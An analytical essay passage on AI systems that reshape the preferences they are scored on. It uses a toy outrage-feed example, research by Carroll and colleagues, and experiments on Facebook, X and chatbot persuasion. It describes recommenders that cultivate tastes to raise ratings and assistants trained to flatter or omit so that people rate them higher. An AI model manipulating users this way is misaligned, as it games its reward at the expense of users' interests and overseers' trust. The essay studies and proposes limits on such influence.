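Asking annotators what they meant can show what they wanted when they answered. But a system that deals with the same person every day may change what she wants and then count her new choices as evidence that it serves her well.

### A feed that creates a taste for outrage

Suppose a news app picks one item for a user in each of ten rounds, either a local news story or an outrage post, which is designed to make her angry. At first, she rates local news 0.6 and outrage posts 0.5. Each time she views an outrage post, her rating of such posts rises by 0.1, up to 0.9. Her rating of local news never changes.

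Ten rounds of news score a total of 6.0. Ten rounds of outrage score a total of 8.0, with 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the first four rounds and 0.9 in each of the other six. An app that maximises the total of her ratings as she gives them will therefore show her only outrage.

| Ratings used for the score | Ten rounds of news | Ten rounds of outrage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her initial ratings | 6.0 | 5.0 |
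| Her ratings at each moment | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Her ratings after ten rounds of news | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Her ratings after ten rounds of outrage | 6.0 | 9.0 |

Asking her at the end doesn't settle which feed was better, because after ten rounds of either news or outrage she would say that the app was right to show it to her. In the same way, whether the council built or refused the park, its decision would lead people to prefer what it chose.

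This can happen even if the app's designers don't intend it. If earlier users who saw outrage gave higher ratings later on, software that maximises the total rating will learn to show outrage, provided it plans far enough ahead. Over two rounds, the news feed scores higher, at 1.2 to 1.1. Over three rounds the two feeds tie, and over four or more the outrage feed scores higher.

### Which preferences should count

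*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model of this problem. Engineers usually describe an AI system's task with a set of situations, a set of actions, the chances that each action leads to each new situation, and one fixed reward function. The paper adds a variable, θ, for everything about the person that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation, and each value of θ has its own reward function. In the news app, θ is the user's current rating of outrage.

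The best behaviour in this model depends on which θ is chosen for scoring. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no behaviour is best by every θ the person could reach. The news app's problem is ambiguous because news is best for a user who rates outrage 0.5 and outrage is best for one who rates it 0.9.

In the model, a system influences a person if her preferences are likely to develop differently than if the system had done nothing. An objective gives the system an incentive to influence her if every way of maximising it influences her. Over ten rounds, the app can get the highest score only by showing outrage, so it has an incentive to influence her. Over three rounds, it could score equally well by showing news, so by this definition it has no such incentive, although it might still show outrage.

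Carroll and his colleagues compare eight objectives and, for each one, find a case in which it goes wrong. The simplest objective is to satisfy the preferences a person has at each moment, which is roughly what a recommender system does when it learns from clicks. In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points for showing him one. But seeing it makes him a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. From the third round on, the system's total score is higher if it converts him.

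Scoring the system on final preferences makes this worse, because Bob's original objection no longer lowers the score. In another example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health while she eats badly. Carroll and his colleagues think ordinary chatbot training resembles this objective, since annotators judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a convenient omission may have improved their opinion of it.

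A system scored on a person's initial preferences can't raise its score by changing the standard, but it can still change the person. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system scored on that initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there. Initial preferences also depend on when someone measures them. If the news app's developers first surveyed the user after months of outrage, they would record 0.9 as her starting point and the app would preserve it.

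The remaining candidate is an idealised preference, which is what the person would want if she knew more or had thought harder. This works well if she likes a post only because she believes a false claim in it, but badly if a developer is convinced that well-informed people prefer politics to sport, and the app stops showing sport to a user who knows plenty about both. The developer also can't determine the right ideal from the ratings. If the app moved a user from pop songs to opera instead of from local news to outrage, the ratings would be the same, but many people would call the change an education. Carroll and his colleagues make the same point by retelling Bob's story so that the influence seems welcome.

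A developer could instead stop the system from planning ahead. This works in the ten-round example because news has the higher rating in the first round and the app ignores later rounds. But clickbait can raise a user's engagement now and reduce her trust in the app later, and a system that doesn't plan ahead won't take that loss of trust into account. According to Carroll and his colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

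### Experiments on feeds

The largest experiments found little sign that feeds change political attitudes. During the American election of 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts. Over three months, however, their views on issues and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly. In a related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut what 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes. A third experiment, which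 removed reshared posts, also left attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

These experiments changed feeds that people had already been using. If the news app switched to local news after ten rounds of outrage, the user's rating of outrage would stay at 0.9. A researcher who measured that rating before and after the switch would find no change, and might wrongly conclude that the feed had never affected the user.

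An experiment on X suggests that this is a real problem. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users (4,965, according to Nature Asia) to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users had started on different feeds, so the researchers could study switches in both directions. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, according to a passage quoted in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

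Part of the explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. But the experiment did not change which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

A more targeted change to the feed also had an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder X feeds during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy. For a week, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control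 groups kept their normal feeds. The study was completed by 1,256 people.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and his colleagues compare each change to about three years of the recent rise in hostility between the American parties. But the estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The last survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Participants felt less angry and sad while using the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

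All these experiments compare individuals, so they can miss effects on everyone at once. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm may change what people write, and moving a few users to another feed doesn't undo that. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that a chronological feed consistently makes the debate as a whole less segregated, though the experiment on X found no effect on individuals' hostility to the other party.

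### Experiments on chatbots

There is stronger evidence that chatbots can change opinions, perhaps because they can answer a person's own objections. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises several experiments. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that people's views on a policy issue shifted when they wrote about it with help from an opinionated language model. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome this change, which is the reverse of what happened to Bob.

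A chatbot can also fit its arguments to the person it is talking to. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4 percent of the time when it had basic facts about its opponent. That figure compares the chatbot with people, so it doesn't show how much the personal facts helped.

### Changing attitudes and having a reason to

These experiments show that feeds and chatbots can change attitudes, but not that any system did so because it would earn a higher score later. In the feed experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts made people feel colder towards the other party but did not get more engagement than other political posts. If calmer political posts would have done equally well, software that maximises engagement had no incentive to make anyone more hostile. It might still have done so as a side effect of promoting political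 posts, which as a group got more engagement than other posts.

Researchers could test for an incentive to change users' preferences by training one system to maximise immediate ratings and another to maximise ratings over several months, then checking whether the second changes its users' preferences more. None of the feed experiments made this comparison. A chatbot could acquire this incentive by accident if people gave higher ratings to answers that had changed their minds.

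### Limits on how far a system may change people

The simplest remedy is to subtract points for changing the user, which Carroll and colleagues studied for recommender systems in 2022. Suppose the news app loses 0.6 points for every 0.1 by which it raises the user's rating of outrage. Ten rounds of outrage then score 8.0 − 2.4 = 5.6, less than news. Over twenty rounds, however, outrage scores 17.0 − 2.4 = 14.6 against 12.0 for news, so the app will change her despite the penalty. A larger penalty would prevent this, but it would also stop a music app from introducing anyone to opera.

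Carroll and colleagues propose a more selective rule. A system may change a person only if the outcome is at least as good as inaction, judged by every set of preferences she could come to have. If inaction means that the user gets local news anyway, the rule forbids ten rounds of outrage, because they score below news on her initial ratings. But if inaction means no feed, which is worth nothing to her, the rule allows ten rounds of outrage, because they score 5.0 even on her initial ratings. The result depends on what counts as inaction. They admit that the rule is also very cautious, and in some of their examples it allows only inaction.

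Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose five constraints on how they do it.

- A system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper commitments.
- She should be able to endorse the whole course of events when she looks back on it.
- The system should keep its influence within a fixed budget.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
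- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The news app example shows how much depends on the budget. A user who has come to rate outrage at 0.9 will endorse the feed that changed her rating, so the feed passes the test of whether she approves in retrospect. The posts that infuriate her may also be accurate. The first constraint would help if she also valued being calm or fair to opponents, but the app would need information about those values.

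Kanwal and Tran measure influence by adding up the gaps between the user's preferences at each moment and what they would have been under some baseline. Ten rounds of outrage produce gaps of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, followed by six of 0.4, for a total of 3.0. Suppose the budget is 1.0. The app can show news for five rounds and then outrage for five, which uses exactly 1.0 because a change near the end of the period has little time to add to the total. This feed scores 6.5, which is still higher than the all-news feed, and it still leaves her rating outrage 0.9.

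A second limit in their proposal fixes this problem. Its formula caps the gap at any one moment, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. With a cap of 0.2, the app could show outrage no more than three times, which would gain it nothing over showing news. Someone still has to choose the cap and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor might be the right baseline for educational software, and acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works much less well for people who are already addicted or prejudiced.

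### Assistants that hold people to their old values

The opposite danger is that an assistant may keep people as they are. Tomašev and his colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant gradually learns its user's values and pulls her towards what it has learned, which is always slightly out of date. Meanwhile the values that suit society keep changing, and people learn from experience to follow them. In the simplest version, with one user and steady change, she ends up behind by

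lag = (speed of social change / speed at which she learns) × (1 + pull of the assistant / speed at which the assistant learns)

The paper's standard settings put both the assistant's pull and its speed of learning at 0.1, so having an assistant doubles her lag. If the assistant learned five times as fast, it would increase her lag by only a fifth. In simulations of a sudden, extreme change, people with a weak pull from their assistants soon recovered, while those with a strong pull were still far behind when the simulation ended. They also kept using their assistants heavily, because the assistants still agreed with them. Tomašev and his colleagues call this a trust trap.

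The model contains no data about real people, and its assumptions largely determine the result. An assistant that only pulls people towards their past will slow them down. The news app does the opposite, moving its user away from her earlier ratings. The model also measures success by how well people's values fit their surroundings, so someone who rejects a cruel new custom counts as badly adapted. Tomašev and his colleagues acknowledge that resisting society is sometimes a moral duty.

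This makes their remedy harder to apply than it looks. They suggest reducing the assistant's influence and making it learn faster whenever the user falls behind society. But this requires a judgement about which values suit society, and a company that could make that judgement would have a great deal of power over its users. Making every assistant learn faster requires no such judgement, though they warn that it could make behaviour unstable.

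### Norms for a role instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. People's preferences come from their values and reasons, and when preferences change or conflict, preferences alone can't determine which ones an assistant should follow. The paper argues that developers should instead ask what makes a good assistant. A good assistant admits that it may not know what a user wants, and helps her understand her options in a hard choice without choosing for her. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to help her harm others.

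They think developers already do something like this. Annotators who judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless apply a standard for the chatbot's job, regardless of what they would like to read themselves. On this view, human choices are evidence about the standard. A news app could have a standard too, perhaps that of a fair-minded editor, who would not fill the page with outrage just because readers had come to enjoy it.

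A standard of this kind removes the app's reward for creating a taste, but people must still decide which changes are acceptable, because "without manipulating them" does not specify where manipulation begins. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what makes a good assistant. People will disagree about that, as they do about laws, and may need to vote on it.

Defenders of preferences can reply that every alternative gives someone else more power over the user. An editor's standard, an ideal preference and a choice of baseline all let a company or an official overrule what she says she wants. It would be less paternalistic to keep her preferences as the main input, treat them as uncertain and add safeguards. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper on changing reward functions, has long argued that machines should be designed to treat human preferences as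 uncertain and therefore to defer to people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that such uncertainty may prevent some dangerous incentives.

The reply is persuasive if the system is uncertain both about how much the user likes outrage and about whether her later ratings deserve more weight than her earlier ones. If the news app is uncertain only about the first, ten rounds of rising ratings will make it confident that she likes outrage a great deal. More clicks can't settle the second. The company could ask her in advance whether she wants a feed that may change her tastes, show her afterwards how her ratings have moved, and make it easy to go back. She might choose opera and refuse outrage, without anyone else having to decide which was good for her.

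### How far the comparison with elections holds

Schumpeter complained that politicians also try to change the preferences that determine whether they keep their jobs. Like the news app, a party does this when it makes voters afraid of something and then wins by promising to fight it.

But a party has to appeal to millions of people at once. It can send different advertisements to different voters, but if it wins, it has to govern them all under the same laws, and a message that excites one group may drive away another. A feed can give each user whatever raises her own ratings, and it does this in private. Bentham expected publicity to restrain politicians, and reporters can compare what a candidate tells two audiences. Piccardi and his colleagues, by contrast, had to ask people to install special software just to see their feeds.

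In Druckman's experiments, the effect of a slanted description largely disappeared once people had seen the opposite one. In an election, the other side has a strong incentive to supply that opposite description, but when a person talks with her assistant, nobody else is there to supply it. She can switch to another company's assistant more easily than voters can change governments, but if that company also competes for high ratings, its assistant may influence her in much the same way.

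An elected government also has to face the voters again by a known date, which James Mill thought essential to keeping it honest. An AI system can keep adjusting to its user indefinitely without anyone asking whether she wants to keep it. A company could imitate a fixed term by erasing, once a year, what the system has learned and asking her to choose her settings again. The experiment on X suggests the company would also have to ask her about the accounts the algorithm had led her to follow.
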